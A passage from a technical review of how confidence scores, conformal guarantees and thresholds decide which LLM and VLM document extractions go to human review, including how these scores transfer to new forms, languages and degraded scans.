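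Recalibrating with a separate temperature for each task helped only Gemma 3 12B, which came within 0.9 points of the budget at 34.8% coverage. Llama 3.1 8B was still 29.9 points over, and none of Gemma 3 4B's outputs passed its threshold. The recalibration also used labelled TruthfulQA questions, and a business would not have comparable labelled examples when a new type of document first arrives.

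### Fields from the same document

The binomial calculation treats every output as independent, but fields on the same receipt aren't, so ten correct fields from one receipt are weaker evidence than ten from different receipts. Gurram measured this effect on fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the OCR text of receipts, with an error target of 10%. Clustering roughly halved the effective size of the calibration set. At that rate, a 1% budget would need about 600 fields instead of 299.

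A second problem arises when a business trains its own confidence score and chooses the threshold on the same fields. The score performs better on those fields than on new ones, so the threshold comes out too low. With a boosted-tree score, a threshold chosen this way accepted 41.6% of fields at an error rate of 12.7%, and the error rate exceeded the target in 38 of 40 random splits of the receipts. Training the score on half of the calibration receipts and choosing the threshold on the other half accepted 26.6% of fields at an error rate of 9.2%. Shen could safely use the same questions for Platt scaling and for choosing the threshold, because Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order and so doesn't change which sets of answers a threshold can accept.

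Tied scores caused a third failure. When Gurram set one of the score's five signals to zero, many fields received identical scores, and the coverage he could certify dropped from 3.0% to 0.1%.

On the full set of 13,859 fields, Gurram compared four levels of guarantee for the same 10% target:

| Guarantee | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| On average, with separate data for score and threshold | 31.8% | 9.6% |
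| Learn-Then-Test, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| Learn-Then-Test, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Learn-Then-Test, counted by document | 6.0% | 2.0% |

The first guarantee covers only the average over many possible calibration sets. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47.5% of splits, so any one business has nearly an even chance of missing it. Under the second guarantee, the error rate exceeded the target in about 3% of splits. The last guarantee is the only one whose assumptions match how documents arrive, but it leaves 94% of fields to reviewers. Part of the drop after the first row comes from a simpler confidence score, so the stronger guarantees cause less of the drop than the table suggests.

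The labels used to set the threshold matter as much as the statistics. Three annotators checked fields accepted at the first level and found only 1.3% wrong, whereas the automatic labels had marked many correct values as errors. Labels that are stricter than the business requires will raise the threshold and send good outputs to reviewers.

### A threshold for each field type

The cost rule already gives each field type its own threshold. Giving each type its own guarantee as well means labelling a separate set of examples for each. With a 1% error budget and 95% confidence in each guarantee, ten field types require 299 accepted, error-free examples each, or 2,990 in total. If the business wants 95% confidence that all ten guarantees hold together, each must hold with 99.5% confidence, which takes 528 examples per type. Rare field types may never have that many examples.

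Gurram sorted extracted values into three groups by how well the page supported them and set a separate threshold for each group. On receipts processed by Claude Sonnet, this certified more coverage than a single threshold. The advantage disappeared when Claude Haiku or Qwen processed the same receipts, and a single threshold did better on two other document collections with higher base accuracy. According to Gurram, grouping helps mainly when a single threshold can't be certified; otherwise, field type and page support are more useful as inputs to the confidence score. These results suggest starting with one certified threshold and adding separate ones where errors are much more serious.

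### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction instead returns every answer that remains plausible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rombach and Mehdiyev, 2026) applies it to WildReceipt, a collection of 1,739 phone photographs of receipts in 1,192 layouts. The model, LayoutLMv2, uses the OCR text, its position and the image to label each piece of text, for example as a date, a product price or a total.

The method uses a set of labelled receipts that the model wasn't trained on.

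1. For each item in the calibration set, record the score that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Find the cut-off that 98% of these scores reach.
3. For a new item, return every label whose score reaches the cut-off.

The returned set should contain the correct label about 98% of the time. A set with one label can go through without review, and a set with several can go to a person, who sees the likely alternatives.

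On 472 test receipts, 70% of the sets held a single label, and 98.3% of those labels were correct. In routing terms, that is 70% coverage with a 1.7% error rate among accepted outputs. The 98% guarantee applies to all sets taken together, so it doesn't cover the accuracy measured on the single-label sets alone.

The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each field type either. The sets contained the correct label for 99.5% of product prices but only 93.1% of tip amounts, which are rare on receipts. A separate cut-off for each type would address this, but rare types have few calibration examples.

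A slightly stricter target can move nearly all the work to reviewers because few of the sets remain usable for automation. At 99%, only 8.36% of the sets held a single label. At 99.5%, none did, and the sets averaged 12 labels each.

The results look weaker when counted by document. At the 98% target, 41% of receipts had at least one item whose correct label was missing from its set. With 40 items per receipt and independent misses, the figure would have been 55%.

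The study used the same 100 receipts to set the cut-off and to help choose the version of the model, which violates the method's assumptions, although the test results were still close to the target. More importantly, it checked only the labels. If the OCR misread a total but the model correctly labelled it as a total, the result counted as correct. Prediction sets need a list of possible answers, so they suit labelling and document sorting better than copying names and amounts.

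### The assumption behind every guarantee

All these guarantees depend on new inputs resembling the calibration set. The calibration examples and the new inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when both are random draws from the same stream of documents. The 95% confidence accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set, but not for a new supplier, a different scanner or a change in the mix of documents. A larger calibration set from the old stream doesn't protect against these changes.

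The calibration set should be a random sample of current documents, including those whose outputs the pipeline would accept without review. Corrections from the review queue take little extra work to collect as labels, but they cover only outputs below the threshold, so they can't show how often accepted outputs are wrong.

Kotte tested what happens when the assumption fails. Within a dataset, the guarantees held up well. Over five random splits, only one of 409 thresholds certified by the most powerful method exceeded its target. Kotte then set thresholds for a 10% error target on one dataset and applied them to another, and 14 of the 16 transfers exceeded the target. The models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so any valid threshold would have had to send at least a third of the outputs to reviewers. Methods that adjust the guarantee as documents drift need labels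 from the new stream.

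## Whether scores and thresholds carry over to new document types and layouts

Shen's ARC thresholds failed on TruthfulQA, but both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions. VERDICT has had the most detailed test on documents. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained its confidence scores on invoices and other business pages, then applied them to two kinds of form they had left out of the training.

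### How the VERDICT test worked

Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values. The locator, a small VLM (Qwen3-VL-4B), then receives the page with all the extracted values and draws a box around the evidence for each one. The calibrator, a small neural network, turns signals from the locator and from OCR into two scores. Value confidence estimates the chance that the value is right, and evidence confidence estimates the chance that the box is in the right place.

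The calibrator learned from 75,469 labelled fields in two collections. One was the DocILE invoices. The other, KVP10k, has field names that differ from page to page, so the calibrator couldn't simply memorise them. The researchers tested it on three sets:

- 15,291 fields from other documents in the same two collections, called "familiar" below.
- 6,229 fields from Form-NLU, a set of notices in which investors disclose large shareholdings.
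- 501 fields from VRDU's registration forms, which agents of foreign organisations file. (The OCBC tests used a different part of VRDU, its advertising order forms.)

They ran the locator as released ("frozen") and after fine-tuning it on 10,500 documents from DocILE and KVP10k. The figures below are for the fine-tuned version unless stated otherwise.

### One threshold on three sets of documents

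The table shows value confidence with all the signals switched on. The last two rows follow from the published coverage and error rates.

| | Familiar | Form-NLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| ECE | 0.031 | 0.193 | 0.354 |
| Error rate if everything is accepted | 40.0% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| Accepted error rate at 0.90 | 5.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% |
| Coverage at 0.90 | 45% | 34% | 16% |
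| Correct fields sent to review at 0.90, as a share of all fields | 17% | 49% | 71% |
| Accuracy of fields scoring below 0.50 | 14% | 64% | 78% |

Gemini read both sets of new forms more accurately than the familiar documents. The confidence scores still got worse, so harder documents can't be the reason.

On Form-NLU, the error rate among accepted fields is more than three times what the threshold gave on familiar documents. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 only lowers the error rate from 18.3% to 18.1%, while coverage falls from 74% to 34%. The scores still spread over the whole range, but they are a poor guide to which fields are right.

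On VRDU, few errors get through, but the pipeline sends 84% of the fields to reviewers, and most of those fields are correct. The 2.3% accepted error rate is imprecise, since it amounts to about two errors in 80 accepted fields. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 triples coverage to 49%, with an accepted error rate of 4.6%, still below the rate at 0.90 on familiar documents. A business could therefore make the score usable on VRDU by resetting the threshold, but no threshold works well on Form-NLU.

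A business that fears wrong payments should worry more about Form-NLU than VRDU, even though VRDU has the higher ECE. ECE counts scores that are too low just as heavily as scores that are too high.

The low error rate on VRDU also depended heavily on using Gemini as the extractor. Harikrishnan and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker extractor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 60.7% of the VRDU fields right, compared with Gemini's 86.4%. The threshold of 0.90 again accepted 16% of fields, but 10.2% of them were wrong. On Form-NLU it accepted 28%, with 27.5% wrong. AUROC was 0.956 on familiar documents, 0.692 on Form-NLU and 0.753 on VRDU, so the change of document type worsened the ranking with either extractor.

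VERDICT lacks OCBC's measure of how familiar a layout is. Jin and colleagues expect that measure to send new templates to reviewers. It might have helped on Form-NLU, but nobody has published a test of this.

### The base-rate trap

The base-rate trap mentioned in the opening section occurred on Form-NLU, where the frozen locator placed only 117 of 6,229 boxes correctly. Its evidence confidence had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, but the pipeline could accept only about 1% of fields.

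At that AUROC, about 2% of the 6,112 wrong boxes, or about 122, score higher than an average right box. That is slightly more than the total number of right boxes. Right and wrong boxes are therefore mixed in similar numbers near the top of the ranking, and 36% of the boxes accepted at a threshold of 0.50 are wrong.

Fine-tuning raised the share of correct boxes from 1.9% to 58.6% but lowered the AUROC to 0.636. Anyone choosing between the two versions by AUROC and ECE would pick the frozen one. But at a threshold of 0.50, the fine-tuned pipeline accepts 77% of fields, and 68% of those boxes are correct. More than half of all fields therefore have a correct box that passes the threshold, compared with less than 1% before fine-tuning.

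On the new forms in VRDU, raising the fine-tuned version's threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 increases the share of accepted boxes that are wrong from 15.8% to 25.5%, so the boxes with the highest scores are wrong more often than the rest.

### Displaced, not destroyed

Some of the calibrator's signals come from the locator's hidden states. These signals could fail on new forms because the hidden states no longer contain the relevant information, or because they encode it differently.

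Suppose a model has two internal numbers, *x* and *y*. On invoices, *x* is high when the box is right and *y* is noise. On shareholding notices, the reverse is true. A classifier trained on invoices learns to use only *x*, so it does no better than chance on the notices, even though *y* would separate right boxes from wrong ones.

Harikrishnan and colleagues tested for this by fitting pairs of linear classifiers to the same signals. One classifier in each pair learned from familiar documents and the other from labelled Form-NLU fields. They used different fields for training and scoring. The table shows how well each classifier predicted whether a Form-NLU box was right. The last column compares the weights the two classifiers learned, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated weights give values around ±0.1.

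| Signal | AUROC, trained on familiar documents | AUROC, trained on Form-NLU | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, middle layer | 0.493 | 0.911 | −0.06 |
| Hidden states, late layer | 0.544 | 0.892 | −0.10 |
| Visual features inside the box | 0.395 | 0.872 | 0.18 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.634 | 0.650 | 0.31 |
| OCR agreement | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.90 |

The hidden states still contain the information, but the old classifier uses the wrong direction to read it. OCR agreement hardly changes, presumably because finding the extracted value inside the box is about as strong a sign of a correct extraction on any printed page.

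Fine-tuning made the locator usable, but it seems to have worsened the displacement and made the locator's hidden states harder to read on new forms. With the frozen locator, the middle-layer classifier trained on familiar documents still reached 0.846 on Form-NLU, against 0.917 for the one trained on Form-NLU itself. The researchers measured the shift in direction only for evidence confidence, and they don't claim that it causes the whole loss of calibration.

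Studies of text models have found similar shifts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of linear classifiers trained to detect correct answers on different tasks pointed in nearly unrelated directions. A classifier worked on another task only when the two tasks' classifiers pointed in similar directions. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), detectors of invented content performed close to chance outside their training data.

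More varied training data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on one kind of lying in Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, well below guessing. A classifier trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so they must share some signal. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues found a milder failure to transfer in VLMs that read text in images. Their hidden-state classifier, trained on charts, maps and web pages, chose correctly between answering and abstaining 76.3% of the time on that material but only 53.7% on three other datasets. Self-consistency, which needs no training, scored 68.0% on those three. When they instead trained the classifier on their most varied dataset, it beat self-consistency on the others, 66.8% to 63.1%. But varied training data doesn't guarantee transfer, since VERDICT's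 was already fairly mixed.

### Which signals survive a change of document type

To see what each signal contributes, Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the calibrator on four combinations. All of these figures are AUROCs.

| Signals | Value: familiar | Value: Form-NLU | Value: VRDU | Evidence: familiar | Evidence: Form-NLU | Evidence: VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.793 | 0.531 | 0.699 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.714 |
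| With OCR agreement | 0.906 | 0.614 | 0.769 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| With the locator's internals | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.598 | 0.697 |
| All signals | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.636 | 0.739 |

The locator's internals improve evidence confidence most on familiar documents, but they make it worse on both new sets. The best ranking on the new sets comes from log-probabilities combined with OCR agreement, which together are only eight numbers per field.

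The paper presents this as a general finding about hidden states under drift, but it fits value confidence poorly. On VRDU, the internals give the best ranking. On Form-NLU, the three richer combinations are within 0.023 of each other, which is less than the difference between training runs.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the frozen VLM directly whether each extracted value was correct, then trained a classifier on the hidden states behind its answers. The classifier's AUROC was 0.929 on familiar documents but 0.501, about chance, on Form-NLU, where the VLM's plain answer reached 0.655. On VRDU, the classifier did better than the plain answer, 0.799 to 0.607.

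Value confidence also ranked fields less well when the form had another field of the same type, such as a second date or name. The AUROC for these fields was 0.050 to 0.133 lower in every setting, for both familiar and new documents. The likely reason is that a date from the wrong box still looks like a valid date. A business adding a form with four dates should expect value confidence to work less well than on a form with one.

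### What about 120 labelled fields buy

According to the paper's summary, labelling about 120 fields from the new forms recovers most of the lost ranking. This is true of evidence confidence. The researchers continued training the old calibrator on the new labels and tested it on held-out forms, so the starting values differ slightly from those above.

| Form set | Labelled fields | Evidence AUROC | Value AUROC |
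|---|---|---|---|
| Form-NLU | 0 | 0.641 | 0.605 |
| Form-NLU | 117 (10 forms) | 0.905 | 0.799 |
| Form-NLU | 584 | 0.945 | 0.908 |
| VRDU | 0 | 0.675 | 0.841 |
| VRDU | 124 (50 forms) | 0.829 | 0.745 |
| VRDU | 358 | 0.871 | 0.769 |

Value confidence, which determines whether a wrong amount reaches the accounts, improved on Form-NLU, but on VRDU it was worse at all five label budgets than with no new labels. The VRDU test set had at most about 143 fields, with perhaps 19 errors among them, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, retraining on a few labels may make the score worse, so a business should keep some labelled fields aside to check that the new score works better than the old one.

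At every budget, starting from the old calibrator worked better than training a new one from scratch. With 117 Form-NLU fields, for example, the result for evidence confidence was 0.905 when starting from the old calibrator and 0.841 when training from scratch.

Rescaling the scores is a less demanding use of the labels. A single temperature fitted on 100 labelled fields lowered the ECE in all eight settings with new forms, but left it between 0.069 and 0.354. A temperature can't move a score across 0.5, and about half of the VRDU fields scored below 0.5 even though 78% of them were right. The researchers point out that anyone with 100 labels could choose a new threshold directly.

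Neither use provides a guarantee. At a threshold of 0.90, the pipeline would accept about 20 of the 124 labelled VRDU fields, too few to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, which requires at least 59 accepted fields with no errors.

### A simpler rival without a locator

Harikrishnan and colleagues also built a version with no VLM after the extractor. This version searches the OCR text for each value and bases the confidence on nine simple measurements, such as how closely the text matches and how often the value appears on the page. The table below compares the two versions on value confidence. Each cell gives the accepted error rate and the coverage.

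| Version and threshold | Familiar | Form-NLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VERDICT, 0.50 | 11.6% at 62% | 18.3% at 74% | 4.6% at 49% |
| OCR only, 0.50 | 17.8% at 68% | 15.4% at 87% | 6.4% at 81% |
| Full VERDICT, 0.90 | 5.5% at 45% | 18.1% at 34% | 2.3% at 16% |
| OCR only, 0.90 | 7.6% at 13% | 19.2% at 27% | 19.3% at 3% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the simpler version accepts more of the Form-NLU fields with fewer errors, and far more of the VRDU fields with a slightly higher error rate. It may be the better choice at that threshold for a new type of form. It does badly at 0.90, where it accepts only about 15 VRDU fields and gets three of them wrong.

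Text search also depends on the extractor copying values exactly as printed. If the page shows "$" and the extractor returns "USD", the search finds nothing. For one currency field in the familiar documents, it found no match for 688 of 1,263 values.

The paper ends with a table of advice for different situations. Most of the advice is based on evidence confidence, so the version here adds the corresponding results for value confidence. Coverage figures use a threshold of 0.50, and paired AUROCs are for Form-NLU and VRDU.

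| Situation | Advice | Evidence confidence | Value confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar documents | Fine-tuned locator, all signals | Accepts 92%, 10.2% wrong | Accepts 62%, 11.6% wrong |
| New type, no labels | Log-probabilities and OCR agreement | AUROC 0.778 and 0.765 (all signals: 0.636 and 0.739) | AUROC 0.614 and 0.769 (all signals: 0.611 and 0.783) |
| New type, about 120 labelled fields | Continue training the old calibrator | AUROC rises to 0.905 and 0.829 | AUROC rises to 0.799, falls to 0.745 |
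| Locator can't be fine-tuned | Frozen locator with OCR signals | Accepts 43% of familiar fields, 1% of Form-NLU, 25% of VRDU | Accepts 63%, 48% and 33% |
| No OCR available | Locator's internals | AUROC 0.861 familiar, 0.598 and 0.697 new | AUROC 0.924 familiar, 0.591 and 0.814 new |

When there are no labels, dropping the internals makes little difference for value confidence. All these results are for single fields. The researchers suggest accepting a document only when all the fields it depends on pass both thresholds, but didn't test this.

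### From invoices to receipts

Kumar ran a smaller test with ExtractConf, the score that combines two readings of each invoice with OCR and image signals. He applied the classifier trained on DocILE invoices to 828 fields from CORD receipts. He gave GPT-4o a prompt written for receipts but left the classifier unchanged. AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, and ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.237.

The ranking therefore carried over fairly well. Kumar reports that recalibrating on labelled receipts cut the ECE to 0.025. He calls this result "zero-shot", but that term normally means using no examples from the new task, so it applies only to the ranking.

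The experiment doesn't show that about 165 labelled fields are enough to recalibrate for a new type of document, which is his suggestion. It used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the 828 fields into five parts of about 166, fits the correction on four parts and tests it on the fifth. Each correction was therefore fitted on about 662 fields, and 165 seems to be the number it was tested on.

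Recalibration also changed the effect of the old threshold. At 0.5, Kumar's precision and F1 figures imply that the original score accepted about 81% of receipt fields, and 4.6% of those were wrong. After recalibration, the same threshold accepted about 97%, and 10.1% of those were wrong. Accepting every field would have given an error rate of 11.4%. The original scores were too low on receipts, so correcting them raised many doubtful fields above the threshold. The corrected score is more accurate as a probability, but a business that adopted it without resetting the threshold would have more than doubled the error rate among accepted fields.

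*Grounding Probes* (2026) found a similar pattern in classifiers that detect unsupported statements in generated text. On an unfamiliar set of questions, the classifiers still ranked answers well (0.837 to 0.943), but the default threshold was even less suitable than it had been on familiar data.

### Why VERDICT lost more than ExtractConf

ExtractConf's AUROC fell by 0.07 on receipts. The AUROC of VERDICT's value confidence fell by 0.33 on Form-NLU and by 0.16 on VRDU. The estimate of Kumar's drop is imprecise because the invoice test had only 267 fields, but the drop is very unlikely to be as large as VERDICT's on Form-NLU.

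The main reason can't be that ExtractConf relies on OCR, agreement and position instead of hidden states. VERDICT without hidden states, using log-probabilities and OCR agreement, still fell from 0.906 to 0.614 and 0.769.

How similar the document types are probably matters more. Receipts and invoices both list items, taxes and totals, so a signal that marks a doubtful amount on one is likely to do the same on the other, but a shareholding notice contains quite different information.

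ExtractConf also measures the extractor more directly than VERDICT does. It uses GPT-4o's probabilities as the model writes the value, and its second reading also comes from GPT-4o. VERDICT didn't store Gemini's log-probabilities, so it judges Gemini's answer with another, smaller model. If Gemini assigns similar probabilities to two dates on an unfamiliar form, VERDICT can't use that information.

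Nobody has run both scores on the same documents, so these explanations remain untested. Still, the comparison suggests that moving from invoices to receipts is less risky for a business than moving from invoices to legal filings.

### Medical documents

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract terms from drug labels and chest X-ray reports. They gave each term an untrained score, its length-normalised token probability. The scores were mostly too low on drug labels, where 2.3% of terms were wrong, and too high on X-ray reports, where about 20% were wrong.

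With a 10% error target, a business could accept every term from the drug labels. If it kept accepting every term when the X-ray reports arrived, a fifth of the terms from those reports would be wrong. To meet the target on the reports' calibration data, it would have to reject 59.3% of terms with GPT-4.1 and 19.6% with Llama-4-Maverick. Both thresholds missed the target on the test data, where 12.4% and 13.0% of accepted terms were wrong. Such misses are to be expected when the threshold is the loosest one that meets the target on the calibration data.

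Some of the gap between the two document types may come from how the terms were graded. GPT-5-mini judged the drug-label terms against the text, while the X-ray terms had to match physicians' annotations exactly.

Error rates varied widely even within the drug labels. In the section on use in children, 25.7% of terms were wrong and no threshold could meet a 5% target. That section supplied under 2% of the terms but about a fifth of all the errors. The overall error rate was only 2.3%, but it would rise if a new batch of labels included more text on use in children.

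### The same request in another language

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested the effect of changing the language of short requests to a voice assistant. They sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to three commercial services that return a probability for every option in a list, and applied a threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option for "hey siri what's the time" in all three of English, Swahili and Javanese, but only the English request passed the threshold, with a probability of 0.98 compared with 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

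Across all requests, gpt-6-luna's coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The error rate among accepted outputs was at most 8.2% in every language on all three services. As on VRDU, the change mostly reduced the number of outputs accepted. ECE did not reflect this drop on gpt-6-luna, where it stayed within 1.8 points of the English value in every language.

The failure was more dangerous on a harder task, deciding how two sentences relate to each other, where gpt-6-luna's accepted error rate reached 29% in Urdu.

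Translating the requests into English before scoring them raised gpt-6-luna's Swahili coverage from 36% to 58%, but the error rate among accepted answers also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. Translating the question and the list of options into the user's language did not have the same benefit. On gpt-6-luna, it widened English's lead from 8.3 to 18.1 points on requests answered correctly in both languages.

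The researchers also tried giving each language its own threshold. With 300 labelled requests per language, Learn-Then-Test could certify an error rate of at most 5% in 63% of cases on Microsoft's service, 55% on Perplexity's and 11% on gpt-6-luna. With 150 labels, the figures were 30%, 27% and 2%. Thresholds chosen without a guarantee gave error rates above 5% in roughly half of all cases, even with 500 labels.

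### New formats in small numbers

A new document type usually arrives a few pages at a time, long before anyone has labelled hundreds of examples. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance claims prototype that uses a general template for documents it doesn't recognise, and states that extraction is worse for these documents. The prototype's default threshold is 0.7. The paper recommends tracking quality by document type and building a proper template once a new format exceeds 5% of the volume.

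VERDICT's figures illustrate what can happen below that 5% mark. If 96% of fields come from familiar documents, 4% come from a form like Form-NLU, and the threshold is 0.90, the new form accounts for about 3% of the accepted fields and 9% of the accepted errors. The overall error rate among accepted fields rises only from 5.5% to 5.9%, even though nearly one in five accepted fields from the new form is wrong.

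## Handwriting and poor-quality scans

Suppose someone writes 7,250 on a delivery form with such a faint crossbar that the 7 could be a 1. An older recogniser works mainly from the shape of each character. If the shape is three times as likely to be a 7 as a 1, the recogniser returns a 7 with a score of 0.75. That is below a threshold of 0.80, so the field goes to a reviewer.

A VLM combines a digit's shape with its context. Suppose the shape of a handwritten 7 favours a 7 over a 1 by 3 to 1, but the rest of the form makes an amount starting with 1 nineteen times as likely as one starting with 7. Multiplying the odds gives 19 × 1/3, or about 6.3 to 1 in favour of a 1. The VLM outputs 1,250 and gives the first digit a probability of 0.86, so the pipeline accepts the wrong amount. A real model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but learning to predict the next token has a similar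 effect.

When a word is unclear, an older recogniser tends to return garbled characters with a low confidence score, while a vision-language model tends to return a plausible word with a high one.

### Plausible words in place of the printed ones

The evidence on rewriting is stronger than the evidence on scores. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* reports an experiment in which Amazon researchers altered words in 1,706 research papers and software documents and had seven models transcribe the page images. The researchers replaced letters with similar-looking ones ("standard" became "stsnbard"), shuffled the inner letters, or replaced every letter at random. The table shows results for four of the models on the research papers. F1 measures word-level accuracy, and the last two columns show how often a model that misread an altered word wrote the original word instead.

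| Model | F1 lost, lookalike letters | Original restored, lookalike letters | Original restored, shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.2 points | 64% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.4 points | 80% | 69% |
| GLM-OCR (a VLM specialised in OCR) | 1.6 points | 66% | 25% |
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.2 points | 15% | 0% |

The researchers altered about 12% of the words, so the largest model's loss of 12.4 points suggests that it misread most of them. It lost only 1.9 points on random letters, so it can copy a meaningless string and goes wrong mainly when the string resembles a real word.

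The larger Qwen model lost less accuracy than the smaller one, but more of its errors were plausible words. An upgrade could reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to notice. Tesseract also restored some words, perhaps because misreading a lookalike letter can bring back the original by chance.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 real pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of Uruguay's 1973–1985 dictatorship. The scans came from microfilm and were very noisy. The character error rate (CER) is the number of character edits needed to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. Qwen 3.6, in reasoning mode, had the lowest median CER at 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for DocTR, a traditional system. But a few very bad pages raised Qwen's mean to 11.2%, above DocTR's 10.2%.

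The prompt included instructions not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable parts as "[ilegible]". When a region contained no readable text, most of the VLMs still wrote plausible words, which differed between models. VLMs also added people to lists of names and replaced names and countries with others. Most of these replacements occurred where the print was clear, so a measure of sharpness would not have flagged them.

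Some failures are much easier to catch. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), blurring pages of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.6% to 111.8%. A rate above 100% usually means the model has produced far more text than the page contains, which a limit on output length can detect. The blur barely affected EasyOCR, a traditional system.

None of these three studies measured confidence scores. Gardella and colleagues leave open whether invented text has lower token probabilities than text the model read correctly.

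### ConfBench

Most document benchmarks consist of clean pages, on which good models make too few errors to test a confidence score. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) addresses this with ConfBench, which applies 20 kinds of controlled degradation to a varied set of documents. The benchmark has 1,346 document variants and produced more than 70,000 field-level results, ranging from nearly perfect extraction to very poor. The researchers tested four commercial and three open VLMs, using both verbalized confidence and log-probabilities.

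Confidence scores were more accurate when the model received the OCR text along with the image. Within Anthropic's Claude family, more capable models also had better confidence scores, but across families the number of parameters was a poor predictor of score quality. The models ranged from almost perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident. Correcting each model's scores made them usable with a fixed threshold but, as with recalibration generally, didn't improve how well they ranked outputs.

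The first token's log-probability consistently worked better than the mean over all tokens, possibly because many extraction errors involve choosing the wrong value on the page. The model makes that choice at the first token, then assigns high probability to the remaining tokens as it copies the value. The first token's log-probability may still not reflect a digit misread later in an amount.

ConfBench also introduces ECARB, a review-budget metric that expresses better discrimination as operational savings. For example, if reviewers need 2,000 reviews with one confidence score to find the same errors that take 3,000 with another, the first score saves a third of their work.

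### Blur, compression and poor light

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared verbalized confidence with mean token probability on 100 photographs of food. Two small open models chose among four labels for each photograph. Ferdous then repeated the test on the same photographs with six kinds of damage, each at three strengths, bringing the total to 3,800 answers.

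Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In most conditions, its token probability was much better than its stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The table shows the conditions with the most errors, limited to those where the paper lists both scores. Damage is at full strength unless stated otherwise.

| Damage | Errors in 100 | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token probability |
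|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, moderate | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, severe | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Ferdous calls the difference between the two scores statistically robust in four conditions, but in at least three of these the model made only one error, so each AUROC depends entirely on where that one wrong answer ranks. The rows with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence, and they show a difference in the same direction.

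In severe low light, accuracy fell by 77 points, from 99% to 22%, while average verbalized confidence fell by 3 points and token probability by 6. A correction fitted on undamaged photographs made the overconfidence worse. Its temperature of 0.5 squared the odds, which raised a stated confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98. That suited the model's original accuracy, but in low light it increased the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model.

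SmolVLM, the second model, rarely produced a usable number when prompted for its confidence. Its token probability ranked answers less reliably than Qwen's and also failed in severe low light, with an AUROC of 0.54.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) then tested whether a threshold carries over to damaged images. The study used the same photographs with two sizes of Qwen2-VL, both compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory. The threshold on token probability accepted 90% of the undamaged images.

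| Model | Images | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Undamaged | 90% | 2% |
| 2 billion parameters | Severe low light | 48% | 12% |
| 2 billion parameters | Severe glare | 65% | 18% |
| 7 billion parameters | Undamaged | 90% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters | Severe low light | 39% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters | Severe glare | 44% | 0% |

The damage sent more answers to review with both models, and with the smaller one it also let errors through. The larger model's 39 accepted answers contained no errors, but by the Clopper-Pearson bound its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

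Compressing the smaller model from 16 to 4 bits per parameter lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but reduced the average AUROC of its confidence score, the token probability, from 0.95 to 0.80. A business that compresses a model to save money should therefore retest the confidence score, even if accuracy has hardly changed.

In severe low light, the uncompressed small model got 60% of the photographs right in this study, compared with 22% in the first, so how far accuracy falls depends on details of the set-up. Token probability is also unreliable on some tasks. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 2,000 answers about general photographs all scored at least 0.9, with an average of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. Neither Ferdous nor that study tested documents, so their figures can't be used to predict error rates for blurred invoices.

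### Classifiers trained to detect unreadable text

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues' hidden-state classifiers are one possible remedy. On questions about text in street scenes and documents, the classifiers chose correctly between answering and abstaining about 71% of the time. The researchers then tested them, without retraining, on four artificial problems: white boxes over the text, image noise, questions about text that wasn't there, and answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

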